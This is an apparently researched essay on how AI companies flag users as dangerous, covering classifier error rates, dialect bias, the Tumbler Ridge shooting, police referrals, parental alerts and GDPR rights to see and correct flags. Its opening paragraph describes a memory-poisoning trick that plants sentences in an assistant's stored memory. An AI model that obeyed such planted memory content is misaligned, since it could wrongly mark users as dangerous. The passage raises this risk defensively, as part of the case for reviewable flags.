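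All of these prompts were promotional, and they worked better on some assistants than others. Microsoft has since added protections to its own. However, the same trick could plant a sentence that makes the user look dangerous, and the checks on Claude Fable 5 cover memory. Someone reviewing a flag should therefore be able to see where each stored item came from and whether the user typed it.

Finally, an old flag changes how a system interprets new messages. Safety summaries are meant to do this, and sometimes it is justified. In the first example, 90 of the 1,090 flagged users are dangerous. If one of these flagged users asks a question that dangerous users ask ten times as often as harmless ones, the odds that this person is dangerous rise from 90:1,000 to 900:1,000, or from a probability of 8% to 47%.

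But the calculation works only if the question is new evidence. The harmless users in the flagged group were flagged largely for asking such questions. The novelist and the toxicologists ask about poisons today for the same reasons they did last month. If harmless flagged users ask the question as often as dangerous ones do, the probability should stay at 8%, and a system that raises it to 47% has counted the same fact twice. An AI model that reads a safety note next to a new question can make this mistake without calculating anything.

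### Uneven errors across dialects and groups

An average error rate can conceal large differences between groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews older research on classifiers for offensive language. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The problem came partly from the people who labelled the training data. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

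Newer tests show that dialect can lead filters to flag more harmless requests or miss more harmful ones. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used an AI model to rewrite thousands of requests for images in five English dialects, then ran them through several safety filters. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. It wrongly flagged fewer in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 30% of the harmful requests in standard English, and 3 to 5 percentage points fewer in African American and Jamaican English.

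The rewritten requests may not match how people really write. But Kim and colleagues also tested typing errors that changed the text about as much, and these did not account for the effect, so the filters were reacting to features of the dialects and not just to unfamiliar spelling. Retraining on a balanced mix of dialects fixed the bias, at least in the open-source filter.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to express pride or belonging, are even harder to classify. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models on 300 social media posts that members of the relevant communities had labelled. The models' agreement with these labels ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak (kappa −0.10 to 0.30) and was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. One model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Adding definitions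 of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions improved some models and made others worse.

None of these studies tested the systems that OpenAI or Anthropic use to flag accounts. If those systems have similar biases, persistent flags would compound them. Assuming independent errors, a false-positive rate of 0.01% per conversation would flag about 4.9% of a group's harmless members over 500 conversations, while a rate of 0.02% would flag about 9.5%. This could happen even if a company never asks users about their race, because, as *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points out, dialect alone can lead to disproportionate flags. A company can therefore look for the problem without collecting data on race, by running the same harmless conversations through its classifiers in several dialects.

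## Who outside the company learns of a flag?

A mistaken flag can do the most damage once it leaves the company, because the company can correct its own records but can't make a police officer or a parent forget what it told them. Keeping a correct flag inside the company can also be a serious mistake, one OpenAI may have made before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

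In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems detected a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young resident of the town. Staff reviewed the account and banned her for breaking the usage policy, but decided not to tell the police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police.

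On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 others were hurt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. Once the shooter's name was public, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed.

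O'Leary wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. By then OpenAI had loosened its criteria, so that a conversation could justify a referral even if the user didn't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI "would refer" the account it had banned in June. She promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of repeat violators, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that trigger an automated flag for violence.

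British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that company leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, September 2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to working with governments and police. In response to dozens of related claims by victims and families, it argued that the cases belong in a Canadian court.

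Outsiders can't judge the reviewers' decision because Van Rootselaar's chats with ChatGPT are still secret. OpenAI refused to give them to British Columbia. It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### What the case does and doesn't support

The Tumbler Ridge attack is the strongest argument for flags that last and that follow a person across accounts. OpenAI's reviewers noticed Van Rootselaar more than seven months before the attack, so a six-month flag would have expired by then. OpenAI also banned her account, but she got around the ban by opening another. According to its *Transparency and content moderation*, OpenAI considers "past or repeat violations" when it decides on a penalty, but it can consider violations from another account only if it knows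 that both accounts belong to the same person. If OpenAI had linked her accounts, reviewers could have read the second account's conversations knowing why the company had closed the first.

It is less clear that a referral would have stopped her. The police had dealt with her several times and apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. The province argues that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That may be right, since officers could have learned something new from her chats, but nobody can check while the chats are secret.

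The case also doesn't show how many harmless people OpenAI would have to report to catch someone like her. The public knows about this account because its owner killed eight people. If OpenAI banned a hundred other users that summer over similar conversations and none of them hurt anyone, their cases would not have made the news.

Looser criteria will probably bring more of those people to police attention. In the earlier invented example, reviewers upheld 90% of the 90 correct flags and 5% of the 1,000 or so false ones. Suppose they refer everyone whose flag they uphold, and looser criteria raise those shares to 95% and 20%. The police then hear about four or five additional dangerous people and about 150 additional harmless ones, and the share of referrals that are correct falls from 62% to 30%.

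Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the police do next. Most people would probably accept the police having a short conversation with each of the 150 to prevent one mass shooting. Arresting them all would be much harder to defend.

Linking accounts through a shared computer or phone number can help a company detect repeat violators, but it could also get a banned user's sister banned. She would then have to prove that she is a different person rather than argue that her conversations were innocent.

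### Referrals to the police

From July to September 2026, OpenAI reported users to law enforcement more than 200 times. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not break the figure down by country or type of threat, say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or give a figure for any earlier quarter. The total therefore can't show whether the looser criteria increased referrals or how many of the people reported were dangerous. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for bans and child-safety reports on its transparency page, but no count of police referrals for violence.

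OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports about two cases. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other involved a farmer, aged 36, from Espírito Santo in Brazil. He allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

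He was released because of a delay in the investigation, according to the Turkish news report *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026), so his release doesn't mean that anyone cleared him. If he was planning to kill his son, the referral may have saved the boy's life.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, that is a serious gap, because a reply can change the meaning of the next message. When the crime novelist asks "And what would the coroner miss?", the question is alarming by itself, but not if ChatGPT has just outlined her ninth chapter. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reported for BBC News Brasil that experts also questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed the need to analyse the whole conversation.

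In its account of its referral policy, OpenAI doesn't say whether it tells users that it has reported them. A company has good reason not to tell them at first, since someone planning an attack might destroy evidence or act sooner. That reason is much weaker once the police have looked into the person and found nothing.

Users can appeal OpenAI's enforcement decisions, and OpenAI reviews those appeals "to confirm the outcome". It has not publicly committed to contacting the police again if it decides that a flag was wrong. In the Brazilian case, a correction would also have had to pass through the FBI and a ministry to reach the local investigators.

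The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge give OpenAI a strong incentive to report more people, because families can sue when the company doesn't refer someone, while an innocent person who is referred might never find out. OpenAI says it takes advice from civil liberties experts as well as police and psychologists, and O'Leary described referrals as difficult decisions that also have to protect users' privacy.

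Better figures could help outsiders judge how well OpenAI strikes that balance. The company has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to particular measurements. The number of mistaken referrals would be among the most useful figures, though OpenAI would need to hear back from the police to count them.

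### Legal requests and child-safety reports

The police can also request data from the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 620 government requests for non-content data (records other than the conversations themselves), 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The figures for the previous six months were 224, 75 and 10, so non-content and emergency requests nearly tripled and content requests almost doubled.

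In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. These disclosures covered at most 392 accounts.

Many of these requests may have nothing to do with a flag, but a flag can still affect what a company is able to disclose, because the company may keep flagged conversations longer. Under Anthropic's retention rules, investigators with a valid order might obtain research that the novelist thought she had deleted. Some years later, they might obtain only its score.

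A user has a better chance of learning about a legal request than about a referral. OpenAI has a written policy on notifying users of these requests, although courts can sometimes order a company not to tell them. If a case reaches court, the user's lawyer can supply missing context, but by then the user may already have been through a search or an arrest.

AI companies send far more reports about child sexual abuse than about violence. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house, and Anthropic made 15,079. The number of people involved is probably smaller, because OpenAI can file several reports about the same user. A report may identify the user and the child and include the illegal material. NCMEC reviews OpenAI's reports and sends them to the police.

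Some of these reports rest on stronger evidence than others. Anthropic attributes 12,614 of its reports to hash matching against known files, a method that should rarely be wrong. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new or unconfirmed abuse material, which is more likely to misjudge an innocent picture, such as a parent's photo of a toddler's rash.

OpenAI sends NCMEC supplemental reports, so it could use one to explain that an earlier report was mistaken. For the parent with the photo, that correction would matter more than getting the account back.

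### Parents and trusted contacts

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's can't read the conversations. If the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents by email, text message or push notification. The alert includes only the information parents need to keep the teenager safe.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on violence, and that it could temporarily pause an account after several such endings. It is working on alerting parents to these pauses too.

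A parent can often interpret an alert better than a stranger can. If a sixteen-year-old loses an account over a horror story, a parent who has read earlier drafts may immediately understand that the flagged text was fiction. But if the teenager is afraid of that parent, an alert about distress could make things worse. OpenAI doesn't explain in its description of the alerts whether the teenager sees what the parent receives, or whether parents get a second message if an appeal succeeds. Without that message, the parents might go on believing that their child had threatened someone.

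Critics disagree about whether parents should see more. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) counts the limits on parental monitoring among the gaps in OpenAI's service for teenagers. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions OpenAI's premise that safety and privacy conflict, and warns that people have used child safety before to weaken privacy protections. Showing the teenager a copy of each alert would be one way to increase both safety and privacy, unless the copy itself would put someone in danger.

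Adults have more choice about who hears about them. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, who could be notified when the user may need extra support. The user agrees in advance and chooses someone likely to be sympathetic, which makes a false alarm easier to clear up. But relationships change, and someone who named a partner two years ago may not want an ex to receive the alert.

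### Other companies

OpenAI and Microsoft already notify some businesses about flagged users of those businesses' own products. There is a reasonable case for going further and sharing flags between rival AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several companies' models. If Van Rootselaar had moved to a different chatbot instead of opening a second ChatGPT account, even a perfect system for detecting repeat violators at OpenAI would have missed her.

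Technology companies already share some information about child abuse through Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. Members exchange signals, such as the email addresses and usernames of accounts that broke their rules. A company that receives a signal is supposed to treat it as a lead and investigate under its own policies. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, links to Lantern to support the company's view that stopping predators takes coordination between organisations. The link doesn't establish that OpenAI shares its own users' details through the programme.

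The novelist's questions about poisons would fall outside Lantern's purpose, but a similar scheme for violence could cover them. Suppose OpenAI flagged her and shared her email address. A second company would know that OpenAI considered her a risk, but it might not have the chats or know about the book. If it restricted her account as a precaution, a third company could mistake the two flags for independent evidence, although both came from the same conversations.

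She would also struggle to find out where the problem started, because the second company could truthfully tell her that it had made its own decision. If OpenAI later cleared her, that would help her elsewhere only if OpenAI told the other companies and they acted on the correction. A sharing scheme could make corrections much easier by recording which companies received each signal and withdrawing it from all of them at once.

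## Why should a private company owe users due process?

If OpenAI wrongly bans the crime novelist, she can't sue it for violating her constitutional right to due process. In the United States, that right restricts governments, and courts have rarely treated technology companies as part of the government. A duty to tell her about a flag or hear her side would have to come from a statute or the company's own promises, so the argument is mostly about what those statutes and promises should contain.

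### The constitutional obstacle

The leading recent case, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), concerned a private non-profit organisation that New York City had chosen to run public access television channels. The channels had to show submissions on a first-come, first-served basis. The organisation aired a film in which two producers criticised it, but later suspended them both, and they argued that it was punishing them for their views. The Supreme Court ruled that the organisation was not a "state actor", so the First Amendment did not bind it. The vote was 5–4, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That The First Amendment Does Not Apply* (2019).

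A private body can become a state actor if the government compels it to take a particular action, is closely entwined with it, or delegates a public function to it. Delegation rarely makes a body a state actor, because the function must be one that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, such as running elections. If an organisation that the city had chosen was not a state actor, a company that sells access to a chatbot is very unlikely to be one. The state-action requirement applies to due process claims as well as free speech claims.

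Users would have a more plausible constitutional claim if officials ordered an AI company to flag everyone who asked about a certain subject, though those users would first have to find out. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* warned that governments now restrict online speech mainly by pressing private intermediaries to do it, and that a broad reading of the decision would leave this practice beyond the Constitution's limits.

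A San Francisco case shows that who cuts off a user's access can affect whether his rights come into question. On 8 April 2026, OpenAI suspended the ChatGPT account of a man whose ex-girlfriend accused him of stalking her. She sued OpenAI the next day, and on 13 April a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) asked whether it mattered that the man was not a party to the case and so couldn't assert his free speech rights. OpenAI's own suspension raised no such question, though it cut off the same access.

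Legal scholars disagree about whether this line makes sense. Erwin Chemerinsky asked in 1985 why society should tolerate violations of speech, privacy and equality just because a private body commits them. Lillian BeVier and John Harrison defend the line, arguing that a principal function of the Constitution is to set up and limit government, as Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’* explains. For now, the courts firmly uphold the line.

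### How much procedure would a government owe?

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set the test for how much procedure a government owes. The test doesn't bind OpenAI, but it is a good way to work out how much procedure a flag should require, because it doesn't require a trial for every decision.

Eldridge received disability benefits, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972, after getting reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, a state agency wrote to him that he no longer appeared to be disabled. He replied that the agency had described his back condition wrongly, but it stopped the payments anyway. He argued that he should have had a hearing first.

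The court weighed three factors:

- how much the decision would harm the person
- how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, and how much more procedure would help
- what the additional procedure would cost the government and the public.

The court ruled against Eldridge. Disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, so the court expected most recipients to have other support while they appealed, and anyone who won would get back pay. Most cases could be decided from doctors' written reports, so a hearing would add little accuracy, and offering one to everyone would be expensive. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed. The test relies on estimates about people in general, which can be badly wrong about a particular person.

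Even so, Eldridge had far more procedural protection than most flagged users have. The agency gave him its reasons before it acted and let him respond. A representative could read his whole file. He could ask for reconsideration, usually by different staff, then request a hearing before an administrative judge, and finally go to court. The Supreme Court ruled only that the hearing didn't have to take place before the payments stopped. In its published descriptions, OpenAI doesn't promise any of this to someone with a safety summary.

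### Applying the test to a silent note and a ban

A safety summary that makes ChatGPT more cautious usually does little harm. A novelist, for example, gets a vaguer answer and looks elsewhere. The harm is greater if she urgently needs to know about her father's heart medication, and correcting the summary later can't make up for the missed answer the way back pay makes up for lost wages.

The risk of error is a stronger argument for giving her some procedure. Eldridge's case depended on medical reports, whereas hers depends on what she intends. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, an earlier case about welfare payments, the court had found written submissions inadequate where a decision often depended on whether someone was telling the truth. The court in Eldridge's case added that procedures should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The novelist is an unusual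 user, but being wrongly flagged makes her a typical case, because when the danger is rare, most automated flags are mistakes.

Telling someone who is planning an attack about a note gives them a reason to change their wording or move to another service. This is probably a more serious drawback of due process than the staff time it requires. If a service writes notes about 100,000 users a year, a tenth of them object, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 5,000 hours, which is work for about three full-time reviewers.

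The test therefore supports a light procedure for notes, such as letting every user record context whether or not a note exists. The novelist could state that she writes crime fiction without OpenAI having to reveal anything, though the system shouldn't treat her statement as proof.

A ban does much more harm. The novelist could lose years of plot discussions and research, along with everything the assistant remembers about her characters. Downloading the data, as Anthropic allows, reduces the loss, but a folder of old chats is less useful than an assistant that can draw on them.

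Notifying a user of a ban also reveals little, because the user already knows that they are locked out. The main drawback of an appeal is that it may let a dangerous person back in. In the San Francisco case, the woman alleges that OpenAI's safety systems had deactivated the man's account once before and that employees restored it. If so, reviewing the ban made things worse.

The Mathews test would not require a hearing before a ban. When someone appears to be planning a murder, the company can suspend the account first and hear the user's side afterwards. But the court also considered it important how long a wrongful loss might last, which is a good argument for a deadline on appeals. OpenAI doesn't set a deadline. A company should also keep the user's data until it has decided the appeal, because a successful appeal can't restore deleted chats.

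### The argument for private procedure

The idea of adapting due process to software began with government agencies. In 2008 the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation was upending traditional safeguards and that automated decisions needed a "technological due process", as Abiri recounts in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026). Companies have part of the same problem, because software with a mistaken rule applies it to everyone and the people affected see only the result. This suggests that a chatbot company's mistakes will be as hard to find from outside as a benefits agency's, though it doesn't prove that the company has the same duties.

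Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) for a right to challenge AI decisions. European data protection law already includes such a right for some automated decisions, but Freiesleben, Meding and König note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that Kaminski and Urban found it "barely articulated". A right to challenge decisions is worth little unless someone specifies who must answer a challenge, by when, and on what evidence.

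Abiri bases his argument on the power of AI companies, whose rules affect what huge numbers of people can say and find out. He argues that even a company whose systems work well can lack legitimacy, meaning that the people under its rules don't accept its authority as rightful. To gain that acceptance, he thinks, a company needs to provide usable ways to challenge its decisions, impartial review and effective remedies.

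The case for due process rests partly on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people obey authorities largely because they consider them and their procedures legitimate, not only because they like the results. People are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision when they get an explanation they can follow and a chance to speak. This could give an AI company a practical reason to explain its bans. A user who understands the rule may keep to it, while one who thinks the ban was arbitrary may open another account.

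Caution is warranted because Tyler's best-known work is about the police and courts, and because a courteous explanation is least likely to influence the few users who are planning serious violence. A well-written notice could also persuade the novelist to accept a flag that is wrong, which would suit the company but not her.

The legal scholar Rory Van Loo has a more basic objection, which is that even companies with fair procedures don't get their authority from the consent of the people they govern. Abiri agrees, and sees the same limit in Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. The lack of consent is a serious problem for a company that wants to decide what everyone may say, but it matters less for individual flags, since OpenAI doesn't need a democratic mandate to correct a false record about a novelist.

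### Contesting a decision or getting a better one next time

An "appeal" can mean contesting a past decision or seeking recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing information that someone can use as grounds for demanding that a past decision be revoked. Recourse means learning how to get a better decision in future. A rejected job applicant has recourse if she learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, but she has grounds to contest the decision if she learns that she would have got the interview had she been white.

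Much of what AI companies offer flagged users is recourse. For example, Anthropic lifts filters after good behaviour, and OpenAI vets security professionals. Recourse suits someone who broke the rules and is willing to stop. The novelist didn't break any rules, so recourse would require her to give up the book.

To contest her flag, the novelist needs to know what kind of mistake the company could have made. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Suppose a company flags users when it estimates that the probability they are planning violence is above a threshold. A flag is "normatively" incorrect if the user isn't planning violence. It is "epistemically" incorrect if the company misjudged its evidence, so that the true probability, given what it knew, was below the threshold. The novelist's flag could be normatively incorrect but epistemically correct, because thirty questions about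 undetectable poisons may well justify suspicion until someone sees the manuscript.

They argue that three kinds of evidence should persuade a company to reverse a decision by its own standards. These include evidence that information was incorrect, such as her husband's questions about overdoses being attributed to her, and relevant evidence the system never considered, such as the manuscript.

The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the company trains its classifier ten times, changing only arbitrary settings, and seven versions flag her while three don't. Unless the company has a reason to prefer one version, the estimated probability that its decision is epistemically incorrect is at least 30%, the smaller of the two shares. She couldn't discover this herself, so the company would have to run the test and tell her.

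Explanations of how the classifier works are of limited use to a flagged user. She might learn that the system would not have flagged her if she had left out her questions about coroners. But Freiesleben and colleagues show that such explanations, even combined with correct intuitions about how similar cases should turn out, can establish only that the model gets at least one of those cases wrong, and that case may not be hers.

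Both papers also propose letting people test a limited number of alternative inputs on the model. That is sensible for loans, but for flags about poisons it would teach a would-be poisoner which questions avoid detection. Submitting a manuscript is much safer because it gives the company new information without teaching the user anything about the classifier. For flags about dangerous intent, the right to submit evidence should therefore come before any right to a detailed explanation.

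Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. For contestability, they require only enough to trigger a review, which means evidence of a serious possibility of error. This standard is fair to the novelist, who can't prove that she has no plans to poison anyone.

### The case against

One objection is freedom of contract. A company can generally choose its customers, and users accept its terms when they sign up. It also has good reasons to want discretion, since victims may sue it over what a user does, as the Tumbler Ridge families have. But a contract justifies a decision because both sides agreed to it, and the novelist can't meaningfully agree to a flag if she has no way to learn what it does or how long it lasts. A fair procedure also wouldn't force OpenAI to keep her as a customer, only to hear her side before it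 acts or soon afterwards.

Another objection is that unhappy users can switch to another assistant. This is a serious objection for bans. Losing ChatGPT is less serious than losing disability benefits, partly because the novelist can take her manuscript to Claude. But a note she doesn't know about won't prompt her to switch. She will probably just conclude that ChatGPT has become vague about medicine. If she uses a writing tool that her publisher chose, switching may not be up to her.

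Users are also unlikely to put pressure on a company over a harm they can't see. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems, from lawsuits to street protests. The outcomes depended partly on how tangible the harm was and whether people could attribute it to someone. A slightly worse answer caused by a secret flag is hardly tangible. Institutions often responded by denying responsibility, playing down the harm or avoiding scrutiny, and even successful challenges were often partial or reversible. The study used well-documented, high-impact cases, which may not be typical of ordinary complaints.

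The legal scholar Evelyn Douek objects, in her work on content moderation, that individual appeals distract from faults in the whole system. The earlier example of concentrated errors supports her. A toxicologist whose ordinary work keeps triggering the classifier could win every appeal and still be flagged again the next month. Fixing the classifier would help all toxicologists at once. Companies should look for such faults, for instance through random audits, and not wait for users to complain.

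But a system that works well on average can still be wrong about one person, and that person needs a way to say so. Fixing the classifier also wouldn't remove the flags it had already placed, so the novelist's would remain unless the company reviewed old flags.

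## What rights does data protection law give?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds companies as well as governments, so a crime novelist who lives in the EU can find out what OpenAI has recorded about her without making a constitutional argument. She has a strong right to see the data and weaker rights to have it corrected or deleted, or to stop OpenAI from using it. If a flag is hidden, the right to see the data matters most, because she can't dispute a flag she doesn't know about.

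These rights cover personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person, including opinions. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland asked to see his exam script after failing. The Court of Justice of the EU held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. A classifier's score or a written safety summary is also an assessment of a particular person, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that the law doesn't cover it.

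The table shows how far each right reaches.

| Right | Classifier's score | Written safety summary | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the records behind it |
| Rectification (16) | If the data behind it is wrong or incomplete | Yes for facts; for judgements, mainly by adding a statement | Only to the records behind it |
| Erasure (17) | If the company has no valid reason to keep it | Same | Deletes data but doesn't restore the account |
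| Restriction (18) | During a dispute, with exceptions | Same | Doesn't reopen the account |
| Notice to recipients (19) | If the company corrects, erases or restricts it | Same | Same, for records it shared |
| Objection (21) | If the company relies on its "legitimate interests" | Same | To the use of data behind it |
| Automated decisions (22) | If a significant decision depends heavily on it | Only if the effect is significant | If the effect is significant and nobody meaningfully reviewed it |

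People who use a model through another company's product usually have to send their data requests to that company. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) excludes content that it processes for business customers, so if the novelist used her publisher's writing tool, she would start with the publisher. A user whose safety identifier is blocked has an extra problem, because OpenAI may have only a code. Under Article 11, a company that can't identify the person behind some data can refuse most of these requests until the person supplies identifying information, so the user would first have to get the code from the business.

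### Seeing the flag

Article 15 lets the novelist get a copy of her data from OpenAI, free of charge and normally within a month. OpenAI must also tell her why it uses the data, how long it expects to keep it and who has received it. She doesn't have to give a reason, and the right applies however little harm the flag has done.

In the closest precedent, the social network X (formerly Twitter) hid the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, from its search results in October 2023. He had shared a news article about criticism of EU plans to fight child abuse images by scanning private chats, and X's software reacted to the Dutch word for child pornography in his post. X didn't tell him. He learned of the restriction from other users who couldn't find his account. Five days after imposing the restriction, X reviewed it, decided it was a mistake and lifted it, again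 without telling him.

When Mekić asked for his data, X referred him to parts of its privacy policy. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the district court, ruled that this was not enough, because a general description of what X might do with people's data didn't let him check what it had done with his. X also pointed to the archive that users can download. The court found that the archive seemed to cover what the user had done on the account, not what X had done with the user's data. ChatGPT's export tool would fall short in the same way if it left out scores and safety summaries.

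The court ordered X to give Mekić the entries about him in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on an account, along with any reputation scores and labels. X denied using them, but Mekić had produced screenshots of labels on some accounts. He failed to get information about a blacklist or a report to the US child-protection clearing house NCMEC, because he couldn't show that X had blacklisted or reported him.

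The right of access is therefore most useful to someone who can name a record and show that it probably exists. The novelist could cite OpenAI's announcement of safety summaries, but she would have more trouble requesting a kind of record the company has never mentioned.

She might also wait a long time. By April 2026, Mekić's dispute with X over a five-day restriction had lasted two and a half years. X supplied some information in August 2024, after the court set a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reported that Mekić had received only about 10% of his data before he won on appeal in April 2026.

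None of this involved a chatbot. In 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a well-known complaint in Austria about ChatGPT that included a failed access request, but it concerned a false date of birth in the chatbot's answers, not a safety record. Still, the reasoning in Mekić's case doesn't depend on X being a social network. Chatbot companies also log decisions about users, and some of those decisions involve staff. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the published policies of five chatbots and found that every provider reserves the right to have people read conversations. Only Google's Gemini warned users about this in the interface.

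### Can a suspicion be inaccurate?

Article 16 lets people correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement. Factual errors are straightforward to correct. If a safety summary recorded that the novelist had asked how to poison her father, when she had asked which drugs were dangerous with his heart medication, OpenAI would have to fix it. A label such as "possible poisoning risk" is harder to correct because it expresses a suspicion.

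In *Nowak*, the court explained that accuracy depends on what the data is for. An exam script records what the candidate knew on the day, so he can't use data protection law to improve his answers afterwards. But the data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts, lost some of the pages, or written down a comment that didn't reflect the examiner's view.

Flags can contain similar mistakes. If the novelist's flag treats her husband's questions about overdoses as hers, that is like mixing up two exam scripts, and a summary that leaves out her novel is like a script with pages missing. These comparisons would give her a reasonable argument, though the court was interpreting an older directive and was not considering AI-written summaries.

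A prediction can be wrong about a person without being inaccurate in the legal sense. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities gave the example of a computer system that puts a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The classification isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never gets the disease, because it only states a higher probability. OpenAI could similarly say that a score correctly estimates how often people who ask thirty questions about poisons are dangerous, even though the novelist is not.

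According to the guidelines, the patient could still add a statement, for instance one based on a more detailed examination. The novelist could similarly add that she writes crime fiction and offer the manuscript as evidence. This is probably her most reliable remedy under Article 16, but it won't change how ChatGPT treats her if the statement sits in a separate file that neither a reviewer nor the model reads alongside the suspicion.

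### Deleting, pausing and objecting

Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in some cases, such as when a company no longer needs it or has used it unlawfully. OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that they need safety records to catch people who return after a ban. OpenAI reserves the right to keep data from banned accounts to protect its services from fraud and abuse. Catching banned users who return is a good reason to keep an accurate record of a serious violation, but a much weaker reason to keep a score that a reviewer has dismissed as a mistake.

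Erasure can also destroy chats that a banned user needs for an appeal, so the novelist should ask for a copy first. According to a legal update from the law firm Reed Smith, a German administrative court has ruled out erasing data before answering a request for access to it. Article 18 also lets her require a company to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim.

Article 18 also lets her make the company pause its use of disputed data while it checks whether the data is accurate. The company may still store the data, but may use it only for a few purposes, such as protecting another person's rights. OpenAI would probably rely on that exception to keep using a note about possible violence. The exception fits a note about suicide less well, because the person at risk is the user, and it could be dangerous to stop using that note while its wording is disputed.

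Article 21 could help the novelist because it lets her object to the use of her data without proving that the data is wrong. The right applies when a company relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using the data. An undated, apparently older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists detecting and preventing misuse among those interests. If someone objects on grounds that relate to their own situation, the company has to stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. Anthropic could easily show such reasons for someone who had described a plan to attack a school, but it would find this harder for a six-year-old score about a novelist whose chats it had already deleted.

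If a company corrects, erases or restricts data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The user can also ask the company who those recipients are. For example, if OpenAI corrected information it had sent to a user's parents or a business customer, it would have to tell them about the correction.

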